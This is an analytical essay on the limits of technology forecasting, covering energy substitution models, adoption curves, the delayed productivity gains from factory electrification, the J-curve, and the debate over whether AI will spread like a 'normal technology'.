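For AI, these results let us forecast the price of a fixed unit, such as a given amount of computation, from a record of its past prices. We can also attach a range to the forecast, with a width based on data from dozens of other technologies. For AI services, the record covers only a few years. With four yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket in Farmer and Lafond's formula is 10 + 25. The 25 reflects not knowing the true rate of price change, which is therefore the source of most of the uncertainty.

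Judging by the wartime results, the rate at which costs fall probably also depends on investment. If spending on AI hardware collapsed, costs might not keep falling as before. The wind power example is also relevant to AI, because the cost of getting a job done with AI includes the time of the people who check the result, which cheaper computing does not reduce.

A price forecast is a poor guide to when a price will be reached. In the solar-like example, the central forecast is that the price halves in under seven years. The lower end of the 95% range falls to half the present price in a little over two years, while the upper end takes about 25. These figures come from the plain formula, which understates the errors, so the real uncertainty is greater.

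Forecasting when a new capability will arrive would be even harder. Every series in these studies records the cost of something that people could already make. We can't use the price of computing to predict when a machine will be able to do a scientist's job, just as we couldn't use the price of solar modules since 1956 to work out when someone would invent the solar cell. To turn a hardware forecast like Max Daniel's into a date for a capability, we would need to know how much computation the capability requires and whether it requires anything else.

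## The energy substitution curve that stopped fitting

We can't predict from a product's price how many buyers will switch to it from a rival, or how soon. In the 1970s, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a think tank near Vienna, believed they had found a rule that could. The physicist Cesare Marchetti and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic fitted it to more than a century of data on the world's energy supply and projected the shares of coal, oil and gas well into the 21st century. The actual shares were already beginning to depart from the projection when they published it.

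### How one technology replaces another

The rule began with simpler cases. Economists had found that S-shaped curves describe how American farmers switched to hybrid maize and how firms copied new industrial methods. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a general formula for cases with two competitors. They assumed that once a new product has taken a few per cent of a market from an old one, it goes on to take the rest along a logistic curve:

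f = 1/(1 + e^(−(αt + β)))

Here f is the new product's share of the market, t is time, α sets the speed of the change and β sets its date. The old product's share is 1 − f. Dividing one share by the other gives

f/(1 − f) = e^(αt + β)

The left side is the number of units of the new product that people buy for each unit of the old one. In the model this ratio grows by a constant percentage each year, like money at compound interest. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln[f/(1 − f)] = αt + β, which is the equation of a straight line.

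Suppose a new kind of furnace makes 10% of a country's steel, and the ratio of its output to that of the old kind triples every ten years.

| Year | New furnace's share, f | f/(1 − f) | Logarithm of f/(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1/9 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 25% | 1/3 | −1.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 75% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 90% | 9 | 2.2 |

The share rises by 15 points in the first decade, 25 in each of the next two and 15 in the last, so it follows an S-shaped curve. The logarithm rises by 1.1 each decade, so it plots as a straight line. Two points determine a straight line, so a forecaster with a few early figures can extend it and read off the date when the old furnaces will be almost gone.

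### From two competitors to five

*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) treats wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear energy as technologies competing for one market. With more than two competitors, the shares cannot all follow logistic curves all the time, because they have to add up to 100%. In the model, each source therefore grows along a logistic curve, passes through a period of saturation, and then declines along another logistic curve.

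Only one source can be in saturation at a time, and it gets whatever share the others leave. If wood and coal are declining with a combined 35% of the market, and gas and nuclear energy are growing with a combined 20%, oil has the remaining 45%. As gas grows, it causes oil's share to level off and then fall. A numerical criterion, based on how sharply the curve of the share is bending, determines when saturation ends. Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose this criterion because it suited a number of past substitutions, and did not derive it from a theory of fuel markets.

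They also assumed that a source in decline keeps declining at its own fixed rate, whatever newer sources do. Later in the report, they varied the growth of nuclear energy and called it refreshing that the fuels already in decline were unaffected, but this result followed from their own assumption.

### A system with a clock

They tried the model on the world, on single countries and on parts of the energy industry such as electric utilities. They produced about 300 examples from 60 databases, and the fit was consistently good. Worldwide, a new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. In the model, the ratio f/(1 − f) then grows by about 4.7% a year, and the new source still has only 9% of the market after the first 50 years. Smaller systems moved faster. Oil took about 25 years in West Germany, and the comparable figure for France was about 50.

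They were most impressed that nothing seemed to disturb the pattern, as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Wars and depressions changed how much energy people used but had little lasting effect on each source's share. Scarcity did not seem to drive the changes, since oil had entered the market while coal was still plentiful, and coal had entered while wood was. Neither the century's frequent and drastic shifts in political mood nor earlier price changes as large as those of 1973 had altered the rates.

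They also ran a hindcast, refitting the curves using only the figures for 1900 to 1920 and comparing them with what happened over the next 50 years. The agreement was close. The largest error was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, although gas had held only 2% of the market in the fitting period.

This result is impressive, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew the whole century's data when they designed the three phases and the criterion for ending saturation. A forecaster in 1920 would have had neither the phases nor the criterion. The 300 cases are also far from independent. Many are the same market with and without wood, or countries already included in the world total, and most cover the same few decades. Marchetti and Nakicenovic themselves suspected that statisticians had partly guessed the wood figures, because the line was too smooth.

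They were more careful than their reputation suggests. They called the projections exploratory and warned that the model cannot predict when a new source will appear. Nuclear energy was the weakest point, because it had only just passed 1% of the market and they could not yet estimate its growth rate. They therefore assumed a cautious 6% share for 2000, with 10% as an alternative. For solar energy and nuclear fusion combined, which they called SOLFUS, they assumed both a starting date and a growth rate.

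Still, forecasting had been the purpose from the start. Marchetti (1975) stated in *Primary Energy Substitution Models* that IIASA would use the model to make forecasts and to check the goals of energy research. Gross and Needham (2023) write in *Toward a New Energy History* that after the 1973 oil shock, the picture of fuels succeeding one another in regular waves gripped experts. Similar graphs appeared in President Carter's 1977 energy plan and in a West German Social Democratic paper the same year.

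### What happened to coal, oil and gas

In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) added the newer data to Marchetti's chart and found what they called an astonishing deviation. The table compares his forecast for the end of the century with the outcome they report. The last column gives 2023 figures from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2024).

| Source | Forecast for about 2000 | Outcome | 2023 |
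|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 32% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 26% |

In the mid-1970s, oil supplied a little under half of the world's commercial energy, coal less than 30% and gas just under 20%. Assuming that these shares would stay the same would have given a more accurate forecast for all three. The cautious figure of 6% for nuclear energy was about right for 2000. The largest errors were in coal and gas, which had long records and excellent fits.

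Marchetti (1992), in *Nuclear energy and its future*, acknowledged that coal and gas had been flat since about 1975. He blamed laws that forbade burning gas in power stations. Because governments were relaxing those laws, he expected gas to pick up again and coal use to fall drastically. He also expected nuclear plant construction to restart on a grand scale in the 1990s. None of this happened on the scale he described. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that political decisions leave the rates unchanged. He could reply that regulations cause temporary fluctuations, which the system later absorbs, but he gave no limit to how long a fluctuation may last, so no deviation, however long, could count against the model.

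Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, drew the opposite conclusion, which Devezas and colleagues quote. He argued that after 1973 many forces reshaped the energy system on a massive scale, and energy sources stopped displacing one another and held largely stable shares. He pointed to the worldwide revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the slowing of Japan's economy, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising efficiency. I think this refutes Marchetti's clock more convincingly than it explains the flat shares, because Smil compiled the list afterwards and several items on it more obviously affect how much energy people use than which kind. The 1973 date is also doubtful, since *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2022) traces the first departures to the mid-1960s, before the oil shock.

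The model failed partly because of its assumptions. It assumed that a source that had begun to decline could never recover, which ruled out a revival of coal. As Modis points out, Fisher and Pry had also warned that a substitution may stop short when part of a market is locked. Part of oil's market was locked because cars ran on petrol. Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed this. Their curves had oil virtually disappearing from West Germany by 2000, and they wondered what cars would run on, perhaps liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. They could have taken the question as a sign that the model lacked a condition for locked markets.

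Price may be another missing condition. Gross and Needham cite a review of 14 past transitions in which each new source became dominant only after it offered cheaper heat, light or power than the old one. If lower prices drive substitution, it should slow when the new source stops being cheaper, but the formula does not include price. In an account of failed American energy forecasts, Berkeley Lab notes that forecasters who extrapolate a trend without identifying its causes cannot adjust when conditions change.

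### When does a repair empty a rule?

Devezas and colleagues tried to save the model by first merging oil and gas into one source, because they come from similar places and often from the same companies. That made the older data more regular but did not help with the years after the mid-1970s, so they also counted energy efficiency as a source. The world economy produced about 45% more per unit of energy in 2000 than in 1970, and they treated the fuel this saved as energy supplied by efficiency.

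If a fuel provides 45% of the world's energy and output per unit of energy has risen by a factor of 1.5, Devezas and colleagues divide 45% by 1.5 and credit the fuel with 30%. They assign the other 15% to efficiency. After this adjustment, the fossil fuels' shares fall and efficiency's share rises, much as one fuel used to replace another.

There is evidence apart from the flat shares that efficiency improved, so the repair by Devezas and colleagues passes Pietroski and Rey's test for an honest excuse. In the United States, efficiency improved by only about 0.1% a year before 1970 but by about 2% a year between 1976 and 1986, roughly when the pattern broke. This shows that people were saving energy, but not that saving follows the same law as the replacement of coal by oil. Devezas and colleagues did not test that claim on later data. They fitted their curves to the historical record together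 with official projections to 2020, so the curves were partly matched to another forecast.

The forecast also depends heavily on how energy is counted. An extrapolation of the energy mix by a separate statistical method had nuclear and renewable sources reaching 60% in 2100. The correction for efficiency moved that date to about 2040.

Modis rejected this repair because it depends on unreliable estimates of world output. He calls the logistic function a natural law of growth but concedes that Marchetti's original model is "unquestionably no longer valid". He instead started again from 1965 and merged coal with oil, reasoning that both pollute heavily. Their combined share then declines along a straight line on the logarithmic chart. He projects that coal and oil together, natural gas, and renewables other than hydropower will each supply roughly 30% of the world's energy by 2050.

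Devezas and colleagues group oil with gas, while Modis groups it with coal, and each can give a sensible reason. Modis says he looked for combinations that yield straight lines. Six energy sources can be grouped in 203 ways, so some grouping will probably look logistic even if no law is at work. The choice of curve leaves as much freedom. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes another logistic model, from 1996, in which nuclear energy supplies about 30% of the total in 2050, compared with 4% in Modis's.

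Popper wanted scientists to look for a wider regularity when an old one breaks, so repairing a rule is not a fault in itself. Dennard's account of falling voltage is a good example from computing, because it explains both why clock speeds rose and why they stopped rising. But a rule can no longer be tested if we repair it only by changing what we count until the line is straight again, since we could do the same after the next failure.

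By this standard Modis deserves credit for publishing figures that can turn out wrong. He forecast that coal and oil would supply 57% of the world's energy in 2022 and 54% in 2025. The Energy Institute's total for 2023 was 58%, slightly higher than he forecast. But shares change so slowly that a few years are hardly a test. He also drew the line for coal and oil from only nine years of data, 2012 to 2020, and extended it for thirty years.

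He is less willing to say what would refute him. He writes that only unprecedented events, comparable to a mutation in a species, could cause deviations. He also writes that breakthroughs in artificial intelligence would leave most of his curves unaffected, because the data already include the technology's beginnings. This assumes that later effects will resemble early ones. The data in 1920 also included the beginnings of the motor car, but no one could have predicted from them how much oil cars would eventually need.

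### A falling share of a growing total

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* that energy sources have accumulated, and that each new one has usually increased the use of the old ones. Coal mines, for instance, needed enormous quantities of timber to hold up their tunnels. He therefore objects to the idea that the world has passed from an age of wood to an age of coal and then of oil. He considers the history of transitions largely ideology and, according to La Vie des idées (2024), complains that it encourages people to wait for technology to solve the climate problem.

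Marchetti's chart and Fressoz's argument are compatible, because the chart shows each fuel's share of total energy and the argument is about the amount used. Figures in *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil, 2006) illustrate this. In the late 1890s, wood, charcoal and crop residues supplied about half of the world's energy. A century later their share had fallen to about 10%, but total energy use had grown about tenfold, so people burned roughly twice as much of them as before.

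Nafeez Ahmed, in *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"*, replies that such global totals hide rapid and real transitions in particular places. Britain, for example, ran mostly on coal a few generations ago and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) goes further and calls Fressoz's claims ahistorical and his pessimism unwarranted. I think Fressoz is right about the past for the world as a whole, and that this is a serious objection to citing earlier transitions as proof that fossil fuels will disappear on schedule. But accumulation is also an empirical rule, and the amount of an old fuel keeps rising only while total demand grows faster, in percentage terms, than the fuel's share falls. In Modis's forecast, total energy use grows by 29% between 2022 and 2050 while the share of coal and oil nearly halves, so the amount of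 coal and oil falls by about 31%.

Smil's own rule, that energy transitions take generations, has held up well for the world's fuel shares. But he dismissed the idea that the costs of new energy technologies would fall exponentially, pointing out that the price of silicon for solar cells had recently more than doubled. That rise was temporary, and solar modules kept getting cheaper at about their old rate.

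Forecasts of AI adoption also need to distinguish shares from amounts. If AI systems come to do half of all translation while the total amount triples, human translators will have 50% more work than before, even though a chart of AI's share would suggest that they were being replaced.

### Why early adoption does not reveal the ceiling

Fisher and Pry's formula has a ceiling of 100% built in. For most products the ceiling is unknown, so forecasters use a logistic curve with one more quantity, K:

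N(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the percentage of people or firms using the product, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half of K. Long before t₀ the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the formula is approximately

N(t) ≈ Ke^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

We can therefore estimate r and the product Ke^(−rt₀) from the early data, but not K separately. A high ceiling with a late midpoint gives almost the same early figures as a low ceiling with an early one.

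Suppose that 0.5% of firms use a certain kind of AI system, and that r is 0.7, so that use roughly doubles each year at first. Here are two possible futures:

| Year | Ceiling of 25% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 24% | 85% |

After three years, no ordinary survey of firms could distinguish the two curves. Both would look nearly straight on Fisher and Pry's chart, because when f is small, 1 − f is close to 1 and the logarithm of f/(1 − f) is almost the same as the logarithm of f. Any product that grows by a steady percentage will therefore produce a nearly straight line early on, whether or not it eventually replaces anything.

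The ceiling is still considerably uncertain much later in the curve. Modis had data on total world energy use back to 1860, and he estimated that consumption was already 62% of the way to its ceiling. His 90% range for the ceiling was still plus or minus 14%, and he calculated it by assuming that the curve is logistic. Fitted ceilings can also be plainly wrong. Marchetti's curve for Japanese nuclear power levelled off at 30 gigawatts, but Japan went on to build nearly 50.

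AI's early growth may also be a poor guide to its later rate. Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed that new energy sources tend to grow very fast until they reach 2 or 3% of the market, while outside capital funds them, and more slowly once they have to fund themselves. In some places natural gas kept up its early pace until it reached as much as 10%, possibly because it could use existing pipes. AI has also had a great deal of outside capital, and it too reaches its users through existing networks and devices.

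A better estimate of the ceiling has to come from evidence other than the curve. A forecaster could find out which jobs firms have tried giving to AI and then taken back, how much they spend checking the results, and which decisions the law reserves for a licensed person. Those decisions might stay closed to AI however well it does elsewhere, just as the market for petrol-engine fuel stayed closed to natural gas.

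## Electrification and the delay before productivity rises

Even if we knew how many firms would adopt a technology, we would not know when it would make them more productive. Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Economists later cited this delay to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity. More recently, some AI researchers have cited it as a reason to expect AI to take decades to change the economy.

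Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together, so it rises when a factory makes more with the same workers and machines.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from reports by engineers who took part in it. In the 1880s a typical factory had one source of power, usually a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

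Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In textile mills, a motor of several hundred horsepower could drive more than a thousand looms. Owners could now use cheap power from a distant waterfall, but the inside of the factory worked as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A foreman could now stop one workshop without stopping the others, and factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal.

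The last step, called unit drive, was to give each machine its own motor and remove the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely all worked hard at once, so a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load, whereas an individual motor had to meet its machine's maximum. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. It did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War.

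The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of electric motors with the productivity figures he took from the economist John Kendrick. Both productivity columns are indexes that equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
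| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share more than doubled, while output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half.

The electric share of factory horsepower is a poor guide to when productivity would rise because it doesn't reflect how the motors were used. One motor turning an old line shaft added as much to the share as fifty small motors with the same total horsepower, each driving its own lathe, but only the small motors let the owner rearrange the factory.

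### Why the layout mattered more than the power bill

Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a factory's products. If a manufacturer at the top of that range cut its energy bill by a quarter, total costs would fall by less than 1%. In 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told an engineering meeting that manufacturers who had adopted electric drive often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. An increase of 25% would cut the cost of labour, space and machinery per item by a fifth.

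These reports came from satisfied customers and from engineers who favoured electricity, so they probably exaggerate the average gain. But they agree on the source of the gain. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could travel where belts had been in the way. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. Machines also ran at steadier speeds because there were no belts to slip.

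Unit drive spread slowly partly because the old factories still worked. Few owners would write off a serviceable engine and building, so it spread mainly through new plants. Devine cites a Maine shoe factory that used a motor to turn line shafts until 1962. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts. In 1904 one engineer called for a complete redesign, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

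Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that the change depended on politics as well as better generators. Once utilities escaped regulation by individual towns, they could build regional networks, and their prices fell substantially in real terms after about 1914.

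### Electricity had help in the 1920s

David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing rather than a few lucky inventions. Electricity fits that description, and the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

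But another cause affected all of manufacturing. Before 1914, more than a million immigrants arrived each year. The war interrupted this flow, and laws passed in the early 1920s ended it. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively and tried to keep their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of these labor market changes and electrification, which had developed largely independently of each other.

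British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Each unit of capital produced more, and TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, but this was still far short of the American figure. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages and could recruit from a growing number of high-school graduates. Britain also suffered from lost export markets and an overvalued pound, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

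We therefore need separate evidence to conclude from the American case that electricity caused the whole surge, or that a similar technology will cause one of the same size elsewhere. Britain's rapid catching up also suggests that part of the American delay was the time pioneers needed to learn what to do, whereas later adopters could copy them.

### Were steam and computers late for the same reason?

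In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had been buying computers for decades, but productivity growth had slowed, a puzzle economists call Solow's paradox.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electrification to help explain Solow's puzzle about why computers weren't showing up in the productivity figures. He pointed out that in 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, and only 3% of homes had electric light. It was too early to judge electricity by that year's productivity figures, and Solow might have been judging computers too early as well.

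In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts tested how general the delay was by measuring steam's contribution to British growth. He multiplied the growth of steam capital per worker by the share of national income that this capital earned, then added the gain from cheaper steam power. For stationary steam engines between 1850 and 1870, capital per worker grew by 5.2% a year and the capital earned 1.2% of income, which gives 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26, for a steam total of 0.38.

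| Technology | Period | Contribution to labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms equipment, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts steam's major effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769, and its peak effect about a hundred years after the invention. For electricity, he accepts David's estimate of a delay of about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Computers were already contributing more than steam ever had when Solow complained that they were missing from the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests the real puzzle may be why people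 expected so much of them.

Part of the difference comes from how statisticians measured prices. They adjusted the price of American computers for quality, which Crafts estimates adds nearly 0.2 points a year to the contribution of computers. That is more than half of the gap between computers in 1974–1990 and steam at its peak, though computers would still be ahead without it. More seriously, his method leaves out gains from reorganisation, which were the main benefit of electric motors. His figures and the factory figures for the 1920s therefore measure different effects, and so do the delays economists calculate from them.

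The length of a delay also depends on when we start counting. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than half a century before Watt's patent. For computers, we could start with the first electronic machines of the 1940s or with the microprocessor of 1971. With AI the choice is even more arbitrary. A forty-year delay would have ended in 1996 if we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where researchers first set out to build AI, but would end in 2062 if we count from the release of ChatGPT.

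Steam was slow to raise productivity for a different reason than electricity. Watt's engine burned too much coal to replace water power in most places, and in 1830 British factories and mines still got as much power from water as from steam. Engineers needed decades to build safe boilers for high-pressure steam, which cut coal use per unit of power by more than half. Devine notes that the change from water to steam required no redesign comparable to the one that came with electricity. Mill's plurality of causes, by which the same effect may have different causes in different cases, makes it difficult to forecast from these delays. A forecaster who averages them combines the time it took to improve an engine with the time it took to rearrange factories.

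Railways were much quicker. The first major line opened in 1830, and railways made their largest contribution to British growth between 1850 and 1870.

Some delay is close to inevitable. Crafts's calculation multiplies a technology's share of income by its growth, so a technology that accounts for a tiny part of the economy's capital cannot add much through investment. But we can't infer from this how long the delay will last, which depends on how fast firms invest. Steam engines and railways together took until the third quarter of the 19th century to reach the share of income that computing equipment had in the 1980s.

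Even David and Wright, who did much to establish the comparison between electricity and computers, rejected using it to predict when productivity would rise. They thought the history could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a surge must follow, much less that computers would spread along the same curve. In their view, the path depended on business and policy decisions that people had yet to make. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, as the comparison had suggested it might, but one success is weak evidence for a rule, especially as the delay was not the same length as it had been for electricity.

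### How hidden investment produces a J-curve

Part of a delay may come from how productivity is measured. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that firms adopting a general-purpose technology also invest in things that national accounts mostly miss, such as new procedures and trained staff.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. It adopts an AI system and assigns ten workers to redesign its procedures for two years. Ignoring the price of the system, the other 90 workers make goods worth $9 million a year. Statisticians count those goods and all 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten workers are producing a better way of running the firm. If we value their work at the $1 million of goods the firm gives up each year, productivity has not changed.

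In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15%, bringing the firm's total to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is 15% above its original level. This time the figure is too high, because the firm is using an asset worth $2 million that statisticians do not count. If that asset must earn $0.5 million a year to cover its wear and a normal return to investors, only the remaining $1 million of the extra output is a gain in TFP.

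| Period | Goods | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | none | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9m | $1m a year | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 onwards | $11.5m | none | 115 | 110 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The error in its growth rate is temporary. Measured productivity would again grow at the same rate as true productivity if the firm kept redesigning its procedures at a steady pace and old procedures became obsolete as fast as it introduced new ones.

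Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software were counted. They inferred the value of these assets largely from the prices investors paid for firms. If investors overvalued technology companies, the estimate is too high.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that productivity at manufacturers that adopted AI tended to follow a J-shape, falling in the short run and rising later. The short-run losses were larger at older firms. The data come from before ChatGPT, when factory AI was usually a specialised system for a task such as inspection, so the losses may be smaller with tools that need less preparation.

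The J-curve can also be used to excuse disappointing results. Productivity could be low after firms adopt AI because they are building valuable hidden assets, or because AI is not much use to them. Someone who blames hidden investment needs separate evidence of it, such as hours spent on training or payments to consultants. We also can't tell from the J-curve when productivity will rise, because that depends on how long the redesign takes. In the example, the redesign took two years.

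### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this history. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that its effects, though large, will arrive through familiar social processes.

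They distinguish the stages by which a technology reaches the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often along with changes in organisations, laws and habits. On this view, a sudden advance in methods does not cause a sudden change in the economy, because there are separate limits on how fast the later stages can happen.

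Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had in effect been copying doctors' diagnoses.

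Another limit is how fast organisations change, for which the essay relies on David's history of the factory. Progress is also limited because some products improve only through real-world use. Developers of self-driving cars needed better cars to collect data safely and better data to improve the cars, a process that took more than two decades. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

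Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a technology can be available without being used much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The essay gives the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both figures are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate appears to assume that people get about 25% more done while using AI. The gain is projected from usage, not measured from output, and the estimate predates AI systems that can work on a piece of software for hours by themselves.

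Habit kept people from using ChatGPT's more capable reasoning models, and a change in the product partly overcame it within days. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that fewer than 1% of free users had been using these models on a given day, although some had been available for months. The share rose to 7% soon after the company released GPT-5, which could choose the type of model for the user.

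The view has become more specific since the essay appeared. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay and a planned book, divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Using AI to make simple apps, for example, is early adoption. Adaptation comes when people change what they do because the technology exists. This distinction helps the argument, because early adoption can be very fast even if adaptation is slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also says that the two authors are now concentrating on AI's medium-term future, and a year or two of data can't settle a claim about that.

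Some readers have been confused about how capable they expect AI to become. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comments by Narayanan suggest that he expects gradual progress over a few decades to something like artificial general intelligence, which could replace people in much of their work. The post objects that "normal" is then the wrong word. That is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't affect the claim about timing, because a technology can change most kinds of work and still do so slowly, as electricity did.

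### The case for a much shorter delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the fullest reply. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far exceeds human abilities within a few years.

Its members argue that AI needs no equivalent of rewiring. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type in the case. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Because AI systems are general and in some ways resemble people, an office can use one much as a lawyer uses a paralegal.

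They add that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In their scenario, the users who matter most are governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies. These companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model in their own research immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay them.

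AI may also make its own adoption easier. AI Futures Project concedes that factories will be harder, especially where owners need robots or new equipment, but expects AI to help with the engineering and paperwork. It also argues that self-driving cars are a poor guide, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the two decades of data collection reflect how inefficiently earlier systems learned, and future systems may need much less data.

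The history of electricity gives these replies some support. One cause of the delay was a lack of know-how, which suppliers could help to fill. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering work for free. Britain caught up rapidly, which also suggests that the change goes faster once somebody has worked out how to make it. An AI system that could study a firm's procedures and propose better ones would supply some of that knowledge. Aggressive newcomers mattered too, since unit drive spread largely through new plants, while many older plants kept their shafts.

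The first electric motors were also fairly easy to install, which weakens the argument from easy installation. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts gained little. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may be at the same stage. The appointment lasts as long as before, the same person signs the prescription, and the hospital treats the same number of patients. The surveys AI Futures Project cites measure how many people use AI, while the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is mostly about what happens after people start using it.

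One could object to the comparison with electrification that a motor could never redesign a factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could do a whole job, including the parts that now hold the rest back. If so, firms could add AI workers without changing much else. We cannot learn from the history of electricity whether AI will become that capable. Some obstacles could also remain however skilled the AI is. A medical regulator may wait several years for patients' outcomes, and a court may require a human to be responsible for a decision.

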